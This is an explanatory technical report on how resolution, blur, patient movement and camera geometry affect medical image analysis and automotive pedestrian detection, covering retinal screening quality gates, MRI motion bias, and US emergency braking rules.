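A retinal camera photographs the back of the eye through the patient's pupil and lens. A small pupil lets in too little light and leaves dark areas in the picture. A cataract, a clouding of the lens, scatters light and lowers the picture's contrast. Doctors use these photographs to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Its earliest signs are red dots, often less than 0.1 mm wide, that blur can easily hide.

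*Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* reports that, among 700 people with diabetes photographed with a hand-held camera, 31.0% had at least one eye that a physician could not grade. After drops had widened their pupils, the figure fell to 11.4%, so small pupils probably accounted for most of the failures. A more thorough reference examination still failed in 40 eyes, 37 of which had advanced clouding of the lens, which drops cannot clear.

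### Distance in skin photography

A phone photograph of a mole has no fixed scale. A typical phone's main camera captures an area of skin about 1.4 times as wide as the camera's distance from it. At 10 cm, a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shows about 140 mm of skin, and a 6 mm mole is about 170 pixels across. At 30 cm, the same mole is about 58 pixels across. If software shrinks the whole photograph to 224 pixels wide, the mole is about 10 pixels across in the photograph taken at 10 cm and 3 pixels across in the one taken at 30 cm.

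Cropping the picture to the mole before resizing corrects its apparent size, but the distant photograph still has only a third as much detail in each direction as the closer one. Cropping also discards size as a clue, since a 4 mm mole at 10 cm looks the same size as a 12 mm mole at 30 cm, and doctors regard larger moles with more suspicion. Moving closer helps only until the lens can no longer focus. If the hand drifts at 10 mm per second during a 1/50-second exposure, it adds 0.2 mm of blur, or six pixels in the closer photograph. A dermatoscope, a magnifier that rests on the skin, fixes the distance and steadies the camera.

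### Movement during the scan

The effect of a patient's movement depends on how long the machine takes to collect its data. A chest radiograph takes a fraction of a second. If the chest moves 1 mm in that time, the blur covers about six pixels of a typical detector, but less than one pixel once software shrinks the image to 224 pixels a side. A network that takes small images may be less sensitive to movement, because shrinking has already removed the detail that movement would blur.

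A CT scanner needs measurements from at least half a turn to make a slice. Euler and colleagues' scanner turned once in half a second, so half a turn took 0.25 seconds. Tissue near the heart or diaphragm that moves at 10 mm per second shifts 2.5 mm in that time, or about four pixels. Measurements from different angles then capture the tissue in different positions, which can produce blur, double edges and streaks.

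MRI is the most vulnerable of the three. *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* (Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix, 2026) gives the length of a structural brain scan as about five minutes and cites an estimate that 19.8% of MRI examinations need at least one repeated sequence because of movement. The scanner measures the image's spatial frequencies line by line, and each line affects the whole picture. Suppose it measures 256 lines at half-second intervals while the patient takes a breath every four seconds. The moving tissue returns to the same position every eight lines, which creates faint copies of it, called ghosts, at intervals of 256/8 = 32 pixels. A ghost can cover a lesion or look like one. An irregular movement, such as a single nod, tends to cause blur and fine arcs instead.

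Some MRI scanners can correct for movement as it happens. They take quick, coarse images of the head between measurements, shift the field of view to follow it, and repeat the measurements that movement has spoiled. *Effectiveness of navigator-based prospective motion correction in MPRAGE data acquired at 3T* tested this on people who moved their heads deliberately. Appreciable artefacts remained when the scanner only shifted the field of view or only repeated measurements, but not when it did both. Repeating measurements added between 51 seconds and almost two minutes to the scan.

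### Multimodal models and simulated movement

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, tested how movement in medical images affects multimodal language models. They added simulated movement to MRI scans and radiographs from two public collections, SLAKE and OmniMed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to closed questions in SLAKE and multiple-choice questions in OmniMed:

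| Model and collection | MRI, original | MRI, movement | X-ray, original | X-ray, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SLAKE | 77.0 | 70.5 | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, OmniMed | 73.6 | 68.7 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o-Mini, SLAKE | 74.6 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| InternVL-3, SLAKE | 77.0 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Lingshu, SLAKE | 91.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 82.1 |

Patient movement in MRI lowered every score by a small amount, 4 to 7 points. Qwen2.5-VL's percentages on SLAKE are consistent with a test of only 61 MRI questions. If the test was that small, the model lost four correct answers, which could be due to chance. But scores fell across models and datasets, which makes a real effect more likely.

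The X-ray results are less consistent. GPT-5-Mini lost 2 points, Qwen2.5-VL lost 6 to 8, and InternVL-3 and Lingshu lost none. Xu and colleagues suggest that an organ remains recognisable after small movements, which fits the last two models but not Qwen2.5-VL. Many questions about which organ or type of scan a picture shows need little fine detail, so the test may understate how much movement hinders a search for a thin fracture or a small nodule. Newer models have also replaced all those in the table.

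Another simulated fault, which depends partly on body size, lowered accuracy much more. When part of a patient lies outside the field of view in MRI, the image can show that part folded over the opposite side. Simulating this lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 54.1% on SLAKE and 48.8% on OmniMed. Widening the field of view prevents the overlap but makes each voxel larger if the number of voxels stays the same.

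Xu and colleagues also developed a remedy that needs no retraining. They passed 100 pairs of original and degraded images through the model's image encoder and recorded how each fault shifted the features in every layer. For each new image, the software identifies the fault from the image's features and shifts them part of the way back. On SLAKE, this recovered 4.9 of the 6.6 points of accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL had lost to movement in MRI, and 6.9 of the 8.3 lost in X-ray. On OmniMed, it recovered 1.8 of 4.9 points in MRI and 2.4 of 6.1 in X-ray. Some of the lost accuracy was therefore due to mismatch. But the remedy was tested on the same kind of simulated movement used to develop it, and real patients move in more varied ways.

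### Movement and measurements of the brain

Movement also biases measurements in a consistent direction. Researchers often use software to measure the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex averages under 3 mm thick, and a typical scan has voxels about 1 mm wide, so even slight blur at the edges affects the result.

Bricout and colleagues simulated head movement in scans of 20 children and young people, making 50 versions of each. Each millimetre of movement made the measured cortex about 0.15 mm (roughly 5%) thinner. They then trained a convolutional network to estimate movement from a scan and applied it to 15 collections of real scans. In 12 of them, people who appeared to have moved more also had a thinner measured cortex, after adjustment for age and sex.

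Some illnesses both thin the cortex and make it hard to lie still, which could produce a correlation between movement and thinner cortex across different people. One of the collections largely rules this out as the only explanation. It contains scans of 148 healthy adults who each lay still for one scan and nodded during two others, and the measured cortex was again thinner with more movement. *Tourette syndrome research highlights 2015* describes a similar experiment with 12 healthy adults, in which the apparent volume of grey matter, the tissue that includes the cortex, fell by about 0.7% for each millimetre of movement per minute. These adults moved about 3 mm per minute on average even when they tried to keep still.

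The movement estimator needed training scans with varied noise, blur and contrast as well as realistic movement. The version that scored best on simulated scans had a correlation of only 0.11 with radiologists' ratings of real scans. Adding random noise and blur during training raised the correlation to 0.66, and varying the contrast as well raised it to 0.71, although both changes lowered the score on simulated scans. ConvFocus, the focus grader for tissue slides, also needed noise and compression in its training images before it worked on real slides.

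### When poor resolution accompanies disease

Some groups of people move more than others during a scan, so movement can bias a comparison between patients and healthy people as well as add noise to it. In *Motion‐related artifacts in structural brain images*, Savalia, Agres and colleagues (2016) found that head movement increased with age among 266 healthy adults and stayed fairly consistent for each person from scan to scan. In *Variations in structural MRI quality significantly impact commonly used measures*, Gilmore, Buser and Hanson (2021) write that children typically move more than adults, and patients more than healthy volunteers. Bricout and colleagues cite a study of 2,141 people that found more movement in those with autism, ADHD or schizophrenia. Pain and tremor can also make it hard to stay still.

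Patient movement can create a false sign of disease. Bricout and colleagues' estimate from simulated movement implies that if patients moved half a millimetre more than healthy volunteers on average, their cortex would appear about 0.07 mm thinner, even if the two groups had identical brains. The thickness of the middle and superior temporal regions, on the side of the brain, was among the measurements that movement affected most often. Doctors look for thinning of the temporal lobe as a sign of Alzheimer's disease.

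*Bias in Structural MRI Correlates of Delay Discounting due to Head Motion* points out that large studies remain at risk of spurious correlations from head movement, because a larger sample makes a biased difference look more certain. The paper recommends including a measure of that movement in the statistical analysis. Bricout and colleagues found that this considerably improved the fit in nine of their 15 collections. But if the disease itself causes movement, the adjustment may also remove some of the disease's real effect.

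These studies examined thickness measurements, not networks that diagnose disease. But a network trained to recognise dementia from the same kind of scans could learn to treat blur and ghosts as signs of it. The network might score well at the hospital that supplied the training scans, yet miss dementia in patients who lie still and raise false alarms for healthy people who move. A single overall accuracy figure could hide both errors, so developers need to report results separately by patients' age, body size and movement, including in tests with artificial blur.

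The same problem can affect photographs of the retina. Cataracts blur these photographs and become more common with age and diabetes, so a blurred photograph is more likely to come from someone at risk of retinopathy. If a network's training set contains few blurred photographs of healthy eyes, the network may learn to treat blur as a sign of disease.

### Quality gates and rejected patients

A quality gate is software that refuses to give a result when an image is too poor. It prevents a confident diagnosis from an image that lacks the necessary detail, but leaves some patients without a result.

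*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy. Nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist, and results for apparently normal eyes usually took one to two weeks. The system could give a result within minutes, but Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses often worked quickly and in poor light, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. Engadget attributes the rejections to the system's training on high-resolution images. MIT Technology Review's report on the study explains that Google deliberately designed the system to reject images below a quality threshold.

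Patients whose photographs were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who could not take time off work or had no car. Some nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed no disease and spent time retaking or editing them. The researchers then had eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patients' medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

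A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Of its 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred to a specialist, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people were referred because of image quality.

Accuracy on accepted images can leave out many of the cases that a screening programme with a gate misses. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The gate rejects the images of 200 people, and disease is twice as common among them as among the rest, so about 67 of the accepted people and 33 of the rejected people have the disease. A model with 95% sensitivity finds 64 of the 67. If 58% of the rejected patients attend a specialist who makes no mistakes, the specialist finds 19 of the 33. The programme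 therefore finds 83 of the 100 people with the disease. It misses 3 because of the model's errors and 14 because they did not attend the specialist.

MDedge reports a 58% follow-up rate for retinal screening in a group of primary care clinics, compared with 80% in specialist clinics. The primary care clinics also had far more ungradable photographs, 42.5% against 14.5%. Medical assistants took the pictures there, while the specialist clinics had a trained photographer. Better training for the people who take the photographs could therefore reduce rejections without lowering the quality threshold. Pupil-widening drops could also help, since they made many eyes gradable in the hand-held camera study. Patients with dense cataracts will still need a referral, but they may benefit from it because an eye clinic can treat the cataract.

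The threshold for gradability is partly a matter of judgement. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites studies in which retinal specialists judged whether images were gradable, and their agreement scored 0.58 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers can make a model more tolerant by including poorer images in its training. In *Rethinking retinal image quality*, Yii, Dutt and colleagues tried different quality cut-offs for the training images of a retinopathy model and found that an intermediate one worked best.

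For brain scans, a strict gate could exclude the patients who need the examination. In *Quantitative evaluation of Scout Accelerated Motion Estimation and Reduction (SAMER) MPRAGE*, all 29 patients under investigation for memory loss had at least minimal movement in their uncorrected scans, so a gate that accepted only motion-free scans would have rejected all of them. A looser gate would leave some of the bias in the measurements. In the experiment with 12 healthy adults, movement still significantly affected the measurements after the researchers had removed every scan that failed a rigorous quality check.

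## Distance and object size in driving cameras

A driving camera keeps the same lens and sensor for a whole journey, but a pedestrian may be 5 m or 200 m away. Apparent size therefore varies far more on the road than in a medical scan. The car also has to react while the pedestrian is still distant and appears in the least detail.

### Pixels on target

Pixels on target are the height or width of an object in the image, in pixels. Engineers estimate them with the pinhole model, which treats the camera as a box with a tiny hole in the front. Light from a pedestrian's head and feet passes straight through the hole and lands on the sensor at the back. The rays form one triangle outside the box and a smaller one of the same shape inside it, so height divided by distance is equal in both:

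height in pixels = focal length in pixels × object height / distance

The focal length in pixels is the depth of the box measured in pixel widths. It equals half the image width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the angle of view. For an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 50° view, the focal length is 960 / tan 25°, or about 2,059 pixels.

With that camera, an adult 1.7 m tall appears about 70 pixels tall at 50 m and 35 at 100 m. A child 1 m tall appears about 21 pixels tall at 100 m. If software halves the image's width and height before passing it to the network, the focal length in pixels and all of these heights are also halved. The adult at 100 m is then 17.5 pixels tall and the child about 10.

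The last map in ResNet-50 has one position for every 32 pixels of the input, so the adult at 100 m spans about one position in the full-size image and half of one after the image is shrunk. Because such small objects span so few positions, detectors usually also use the finer maps from earlier layers. Pixel height is only an upper limit on detail, because blur can remove detail at any pixel height.

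### From pixels to stopping distance

A car travels some distance before its brakes act and a further distance while it slows down. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*,

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Jobert, Delubac and colleagues, 2024) assumes a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). At 60 km/h, the car travels 16.7 m before braking and 28.3 m while braking, a total of about 45 m (the paper gives 46 m). The table applies the same assumptions to higher speeds and shows how tall a pedestrian would appear in the example camera's image at the last moment the car could still stop in time.

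| Speed | Stopping distance | Adult, full image | Child, full image | Adult, half-size input | Child, half-size input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 45 m | 78 pixels | 46 | 39 | 23 |
| 72 km/h (45 mph) | 61 m | 57 pixels | 34 | 29 | 17 |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 106 m | 33 pixels | 19 | 16 | 10 |

Suppose a detector needs a pedestrian to be at least 30 pixels tall. With the full-size input, it detects the adult at 117 m, and the car can stop in time from up to 105 km/h. With the half-size input, it detects the adult at 58 m, and the car can stop in time from only 70 km/h. For the child, the highest safe speeds are 77 km/h at full size and 51 km/h at half size. Halving the input size halves the detection range but lowers the safe speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

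### The US emergency braking rule

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a standard for it called FMVSS 127. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. They will also have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph. Jobert and colleagues write that a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian altogether at 60 km/h (37 mph). According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, the federal test equipment includes adult and child mannequins.

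The standard's deadline is still uncertain. NHTSA originally gave most carmakers until 1 September 2029. In November 2024 it corrected a test scenario and clarified the warning signals but refused other changes carmakers had requested, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The carmakers' trade group then went to court. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, reports that the case is still pending and that the group calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic.

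On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031. The agency is still asking for comments, and the 2029 deadline stands until it issues a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

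NHTSA attributes the delay to the technology progressing less than expected. In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Too few pixels could contribute to the trouble at high speed, since a faster car has to detect objects from further away. But higher speed also leaves less time for every other part of the system, and most current systems combine the camera with radar, which measures distance directly. The agency does not separate these causes in its summary.

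### Small pedestrians in driving benchmarks

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, introduce a set of 4,000 pairs of colour and thermal images from roads around Grenoble. Thermal cameras record the heat that people and objects give off, so they work without light. Lynred, which makes thermal sensors, supported the work and employs two of the five authors.

The two thermal cameras in one study both produce images of 640 × 480 pixels, but pedestrians appear at different sizes in them. At 50 m, an adult 1.75 m tall is 28.8 pixels tall in one camera's images and 40.8 in the other's. A child 1 m tall is 16.5 and 23.3 pixels tall. For FLIR ADAS, an older thermal dataset, the study gives 26.8 pixels for the adult and 11.9 for the child. Those two values are inconsistent, because height in pixels is proportional to real height at a given distance, which would make the child 15.3 pixels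 tall if the adult is 26.8.

Arbez and colleagues chose 50 m as the distance at which a car travelling at 62 mph must detect a pedestrian. To stop within that distance, the car would have to react almost instantly and decelerate at about 0.8 g. The 62 mph requirement applies to braking for vehicles ahead, while the limit for pedestrian braking is 45 mph. At 45 mph, with a one-second reaction and a deceleration of 0.5 g, the car needs 61 m to stop. At that distance, the adult would cover about 23 and 33 pixels in the two cameras' images, and the child only 13 and 19.

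More than 35% of the people labelled in the new test set and in FLIR ADAS's validation set are 29 pixels tall or less. YOLOv8n, a small and fast convolutional detector trained to find people in the new images, reached a mean average precision of 0.60 on the thermal test images and 0.51 on the colour ones. Each score covers people at all distances, so the failure rate at long range could be much higher than the scores suggest.

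The colour images had more pixels on each object, so pixel count alone does not determine the score. The colour camera's focal length was about 1,750 pixels, which makes an adult about 61 pixels tall at 50 m. But if the detector used its default input size of 640 pixels, software shrank the colour images to half size and left the thermal ones unchanged, which would have removed most of this advantage. People also stand out from a cool background in thermal images, even in the dark.

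The scoring method also penalises small objects, as Dice does with thin layers of fat. A predicted box counts as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. If a distant pedestrian is 4 pixels wide and 10 tall, a box of the right size placed one pixel too far right and two too low shares 24 pixels with the true box. Together the two boxes cover 56 pixels, so the score is 0.43 and the detection counts as an error. For a nearer pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 40 tall, the same shift gives a score of 0.80. Some low scores for distant pedestrians therefore reflect slightly misplaced boxes that could still be accurate enough to trigger the brakes.

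### The 20-pixel rule for thermal cameras

Jobert and colleagues state that a pedestrian needs to be only about 20 pixels tall in a thermal image for a typical neural network to detect them with high confidence. They call this rule empirical and conservative. Most of the team work for Lynred, which makes thermal cameras, and the others work for Saint-Gobain, a glassmaker that developed a windscreen for those cameras. The other source they cite for the rule is FLIR, a competitor of Lynred.

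They tested the rule with two thermal cameras in a trial with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The people recorded included a woman 1.65 m tall, a man 1.75 m tall, a cyclist, and a man with a dog. The team filmed them at increasing distances in a rural and an urban setting, by day, at dusk and at night. The team trained the detector, a version of ResNet50, on 5,700 pairs of thermal and colour images. Its average confidence stayed above 80% up to 90 m with the smaller camera and 140 m with the larger one. By the pinhole formula, a person 1.7 m tall was about 10 pixels tall at 90 m in the smaller camera's images. For the larger camera, the paper gives 15 pixels at 140 m, although the formula gives 14.

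Both results are below 20 pixels, so they support the rule for adults in those conditions. But average confidence is a weak measure of safety, because a detector could be very confident about most pedestrians and miss a few completely. The paper does not report how many pedestrians the detector missed at each distance or how often it raised false alarms. A developer can extend the detector's range by accepting detections with lower confidence, but this increases the risk of unnecessary braking. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports complaints from truck drivers about automatic brakes that reacted to the shadow of an overpass.

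The detector also reached the same confidence at different pixel heights on the two cameras, so no single pixel height fits both. In another test, the team compared two thermal cameras with similar views and pixel widths of 12 µm and 8.5 µm. Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a lens, made the images with smaller pixels blurrier, but the detector's confidence was no lower. Pedestrian detection in thermal images may therefore need only the outline of a warm figure. The same pixel count may not be enough for a colour camera, where a pedestrian's clothes can blend into the background.

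The 20-pixel rule is least convincing for children, because the trial did not include any. Jobert and colleagues propose a small, cheap thermal camera for emergency braking, with a 4.2 mm lens and pixels 8.5 µm wide, which gives a focal length of about 494 pixels. At 46 m, the stopping distance they give for 60 km/h, a 1.7 m adult would be about 18 pixels tall, close to the recommended 20, and a 1 m child would be about 11. The trial suggests that 10 pixels can be enough for an adult, but a child's body has different proportions, so the camera needs a separate test with children.

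### Children and detection at a distance

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) compared how well children and adults are detected in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulator can place different pedestrians in the same town and weather, which is impossible on a real road. The researchers ran a separate simulation for each type of pedestrian and level of fog, and collected about 1,000 images from each. They passed the images to DETR, a transformer-based detector trained on everyday photographs.

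DETR detected children less well than adults at every level of fog. Without fog, its recall (the share of pedestrians it found) differed between body sizes by as much as 9.45 points or as little as 0.22, depending on which simulated characters the researchers compared. In the thickest fog, the largest gap was 4.95 points. Performance generally fell as the fog thickened, so the gap probably narrowed because DETR got worse at detecting everyone.

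The gap in confidence between children and adults disappeared for nearby pedestrians. This fits the pinhole formula, since even a child covers many pixels at close range. But the researchers sorted pedestrians into "closer", "midway" and "farther" by the area of their boxes in the image, not by their distance in metres. A child can therefore fall into the "farther" group while an adult at the same distance falls into the "midway" group. The confidence measure also leaves out the most serious failures, the pedestrians that DETR missed, because it covers only those it found.

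These results do not show whether DETR missed children because they covered fewer pixels or because its training photographs contained too few of them. Comparing children and adults at equal pixel height could distinguish these explanations. For example, a 1 m tall child at 59 m is as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult at 100 m. If DETR found both equally often, pixel height would explain the gap. If it still missed more children, training on more images of children might help.

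Road tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA) show that distance is not the only problem. In *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (AAA, 2019), cars travelling at 20 mph avoided 40% of collisions with an adult dummy crossing the road and 11% of those with a child dummy. A car at that speed can stop in about 17 m. At that distance, a 1 m child would be about 120 pixels tall in the example camera's image and 60 pixels tall in a half-size input, so a lack of pixels is an unlikely cause of the gap between the two results. Differences between the scenarios, such as how early the dummy came into view, could explain more of it. Newer cars may perform better than those tested.

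### The cost of shrinking the input

Developers shrink camera images because the computation in a convolutional network grows with the number of pixels. *Exploring Camera Encoder Designs for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Lakshmanan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on a private dataset of two million scenes from eight cameras, with images up to 3,840 × 2,160 pixels and labelled objects up to 250 m away. The network located cars, trucks, people and bikes in three dimensions. Removing its initial shrinking step doubled the width and height of the input and raised mean average precision by 2 points, but required four times as much computation.

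The 2-point gain, which looks small for the extra computation, is an average over all distances and four types of object. Nearby cars have plenty of pixels at either input size, so most of the gain may come from distant or small objects. Lakshmanan and colleagues state that the larger input particularly helps with distant objects, but they give no scores by distance. If only a fifth of the objects benefited, a 2-point average could correspond to a gain of roughly 10 points for those objects.

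The whole redesign raised mean average precision from 72.8% to 79.2%, and about 4.4 of those 6.4 points came from changes to the network other than the larger input. The team found that extra layers helped most in the early stages, where the feature maps are still fine enough to represent small objects. They could reduce the number of features in the later stages without losing accuracy.

A developer could also keep full resolution only where distant objects appear. Suppose the example camera takes images 1,080 pixels high and sits 1.4 m above a flat road. Every 1.7 m adult more than 50 m away then fits in a strip 70 pixels high around the horizon. A strip 270 pixels high would leave room for hills and the car's pitching. Processing this strip at full size and the whole image at half size would take about twice as much computation as the half-size image alone, while processing the whole image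 at full size would take four times as much. Lakshmanan and colleagues mention that there may be ways to use high-resolution detail with less computation, but they did not test any. Another option is a second camera with a narrow view, which puts more pixels on distant objects without enlarging the input.

### When the camera changes

A network that uses a single camera must infer distance from clues such as apparent size, because the camera does not measure distance directly. If the training images show adults 70 pixels tall at 50 m, the network learns to associate that height with that distance. The association fails when a carmaker changes the lens or sensor, or when software scales the image differently.

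The size of the error follows from the pinhole formula. An object of height *H* at a true distance *d*(true) has a height in the new camera's image of

*h* = *f*(deployed) × *H* / *d*(true)

A network that relies on apparent size still uses the old focal length, so it predicts

*d*(predicted) = *f*(training) × *H* / *h*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*d*(predicted) / *d*(true) = *f*(training) / *f*(deployed)

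If a developer trains a network on full-size images and then halves the width and height of the input without retraining, the focal length in pixels halves and every object seems twice as far away to the network. The error factor is the same for every object because the object's height cancels out of the ratio between estimated and true distance.

The two thermal cameras that Arbez and colleagues used both have lenses with a focal length of about 14 mm, but their pixels are 17 µm and 12 µm wide, so their focal lengths in pixels are about 824 and 1,167. A network trained with the first camera and moved to the second would estimate that a pedestrian 50 m away was only 35 m away, and the car might brake too early. A network moved from the second camera to the first would estimate 71 m for the same pedestrian.

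Overestimating the distance is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h starts to react when the network places a pedestrian 45 m away. If the 824-pixel camera has replaced the 1,167-pixel one, the pedestrian is really 32 m away. The car covers 17 m before the brakes act and has 15 m left, but it needs 28 m to stop. It would hit the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. Radar could prevent this by measuring the distance separately.

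Networks can also judge distance from where an object touches the road. On a flat road, the number of pixels between that point and the horizon above it equals the focal length in pixels times the camera's height, divided by the object's distance. Estimates made this way have the same focal-length error and also depend on how the camera is mounted. With the example camera 1.4 m above the road, an object at 100 m touches the road 29 pixels below the horizon. If the camera tilts by 0.1°, that point moves by 3.6 pixels, which changes the estimated distance by more than a tenth.

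Tests across datasets show how badly a detector can fail when the camera and scene change together. Arbez and colleagues trained YOLOv8n on one thermal dataset at a time and tested it on the others. LLVIP comes from fixed surveillance cameras, M3FD from cars and fixed cameras in China, and the other two from cars. The table gives the mean average precision for detecting people:

| Training set | Tested on LLVIP | Tested on FLIR ADAS | Tested on M3FD | Tested on Lynred |
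|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| FLIR ADAS | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| M3FD | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Lynred | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The detector trained on LLVIP found nearly everyone in LLVIP's test images but failed on the other datasets. People in LLVIP are larger in the image and vary less in size, so its training included few small ones. The detector trained on the Lynred images, which include people only 10 pixels tall, scored higher on LLVIP than on its own test set. This suggests that a detector trained on many sizes can find large pedestrians, but that training on large pedestrians is not enough to find small ones.

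Object size cannot explain all the failures, however. People in the M3FD and Lynred images have a similar range of pixel heights, but the detector trained on M3FD scored only 0.34 on Lynred images. The datasets also differ in weather, viewpoint, image processing and labelling. These tests measured detection, not distance, so they do not confirm the size of the depth error that the formula predicts.

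### Normalising to a standard camera

If the focal length is known, software can correct the error by converting every image to match a standard camera. One method multiplies each image's width and height by the standard focal length divided by the actual one. With a standard of 1,167 pixels, software would enlarge images from the 824-pixel camera by a factor of 1.42, from 640 to about 907 pixels wide. An adult at 50 m would then be 40.8 pixels tall in images from either camera, and the network could use one rule to estimate distance from height in pixels.

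The other method rescales the distances instead of the image. During training, software multiplies each true distance by the standard focal length divided by the actual one, and the network learns to predict the result. In use, software reverses the calculation on each prediction. This avoids the extra computation that a larger image requires and the loss of detail from shrinking one. Both methods need the focal length, in pixels, of the image that reaches the network, so developers have to update it whenever they change the resizing, but not when they change only the cropping.

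Neither method adds detail. Normalisation removes the consistent error in distance, but random errors remain larger for small objects. A one-pixel error in the height of a 35-pixel adult at 100 m changes the estimated distance by about 3 m. With a half-size input, the same error changes it by about 6 m.

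## Blur from windscreens, lenses and vehicle motion

Even when a pedestrian covers enough pixels, the windscreen, the lens and movement during the exposure can remove detail from the image. The amount lost differs between cars and between journeys.

### Wavefront errors

Light from a distant point reaches the car as flat wavefronts. A perfect lens bends each one into part of a sphere, which shrinks to a point on the sensor. If the windscreen is slightly thicker in one place, light passing through that place arrives late. The light then spreads over a patch of the sensor, called the point spread function (PSF), instead of converging to a point.

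Engineers describe the error with a map, *W*, of how far the wavefront runs ahead or behind at each point of the lens's opening, or aperture. They write the map as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials:

*W*(ρ, φ) = Σ *c*ₙ *Z*ₙ(ρ, φ)

Here ρ is the distance from the aperture's centre as a fraction of its radius, and φ is the angle around the centre. Each coefficient *c*ₙ is the amount of one shape, often stated in wavelengths of light. The first three shapes shift or tilt the whole wavefront, which can displace or distort the image but does not blur it. The next three cause most of the blur from windscreens:

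| Shape | Formula | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Oblique astigmatism | *Z*₃ = √6 ρ² sin 2φ | The two diagonal directions focus at different depths |
| Defocus | *Z*₄ = √3 (2ρ² − 1) | All directions focus in front of the sensor or behind it, so a point becomes a disc |
| Vertical astigmatism | *Z*₅ = √6 ρ² cos 2φ | The horizontal and vertical directions focus at different depths |

Higher terms describe more complicated errors, such as coma, which gives each point a tail like a comet's.

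### Windscreens and telephoto cameras

A windscreen is curved and varies slightly in thickness, so it acts as a weak lens. Its refractive power in dioptres is one divided by its focal length in metres. A power *D* bends a ray that passes at a distance *h* from the centre by an angle of about *hD*. Rays from opposite edges of the camera's aperture therefore end up at an angle of aperture × *D* to each other, and a camera focused on distant objects records a disc:

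blur in pixels ≈ focal length in pixels × aperture width × refractive power

If the glass in front of the camera had a power of 0.05 dioptres, the example camera, with a focal length of 2,059 pixels and an aperture of 3 mm, would record a blur disc 0.3 pixels wide, which is too small to matter. A telephoto camera with the same pixels and four times the focal length needs an aperture four times as wide to form an equally bright image, so its blur disc would be 16 times as wide, at 4.9 pixels. An adult at 100 m would be 140 pixels tall in the telephoto image instead of 35, but the windscreen would cancel much of the benefit of the longer lens because only about 28 blur discs would fit along that height.

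Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, write that windscreen blur was always narrower than one pixel in standard car cameras, but no longer is in telephoto cameras. Carmakers use telephoto cameras to detect distant objects at motorway speeds, so the blur affects the images where detail is already scarcest.

Every windscreen has its own pattern of aberrations, which creates a resolution shift between cars. Developers typically collect training images with a small fleet of test vehicles, so a network might learn from a million images taken through only a handful of windscreens. Some datasets include no images taken through a windscreen because the camera was on the roof.

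### Testing the glass without the camera

Suppliers test windscreens before the carmaker fits them, traditionally by measuring refractive power in the horizontal and vertical directions. Wolf and colleagues showed that these measurements cannot detect oblique astigmatism. Refractive power in a given direction is the second derivative of *W* in that direction. Oblique astigmatism is 2√6 *xy*, where *x* and *y* are the horizontal and vertical positions in the aperture, so its second derivative is zero along both axes. A windscreen could therefore pass the test and still blur the image. An additional measurement along a diagonal would reveal the error.

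Some suppliers and researchers propose measuring MTF instead, but the MTF of the glass alone does not predict the sharpness of the assembled system. In one test, placing a windscreen in front of a camera lowered the measured contrast from 52% to 39% in the vertical direction but raised it from about 46% to 53% in the horizontal. The camera had been slightly out of focus, and the windscreen partly corrected this horizontally.

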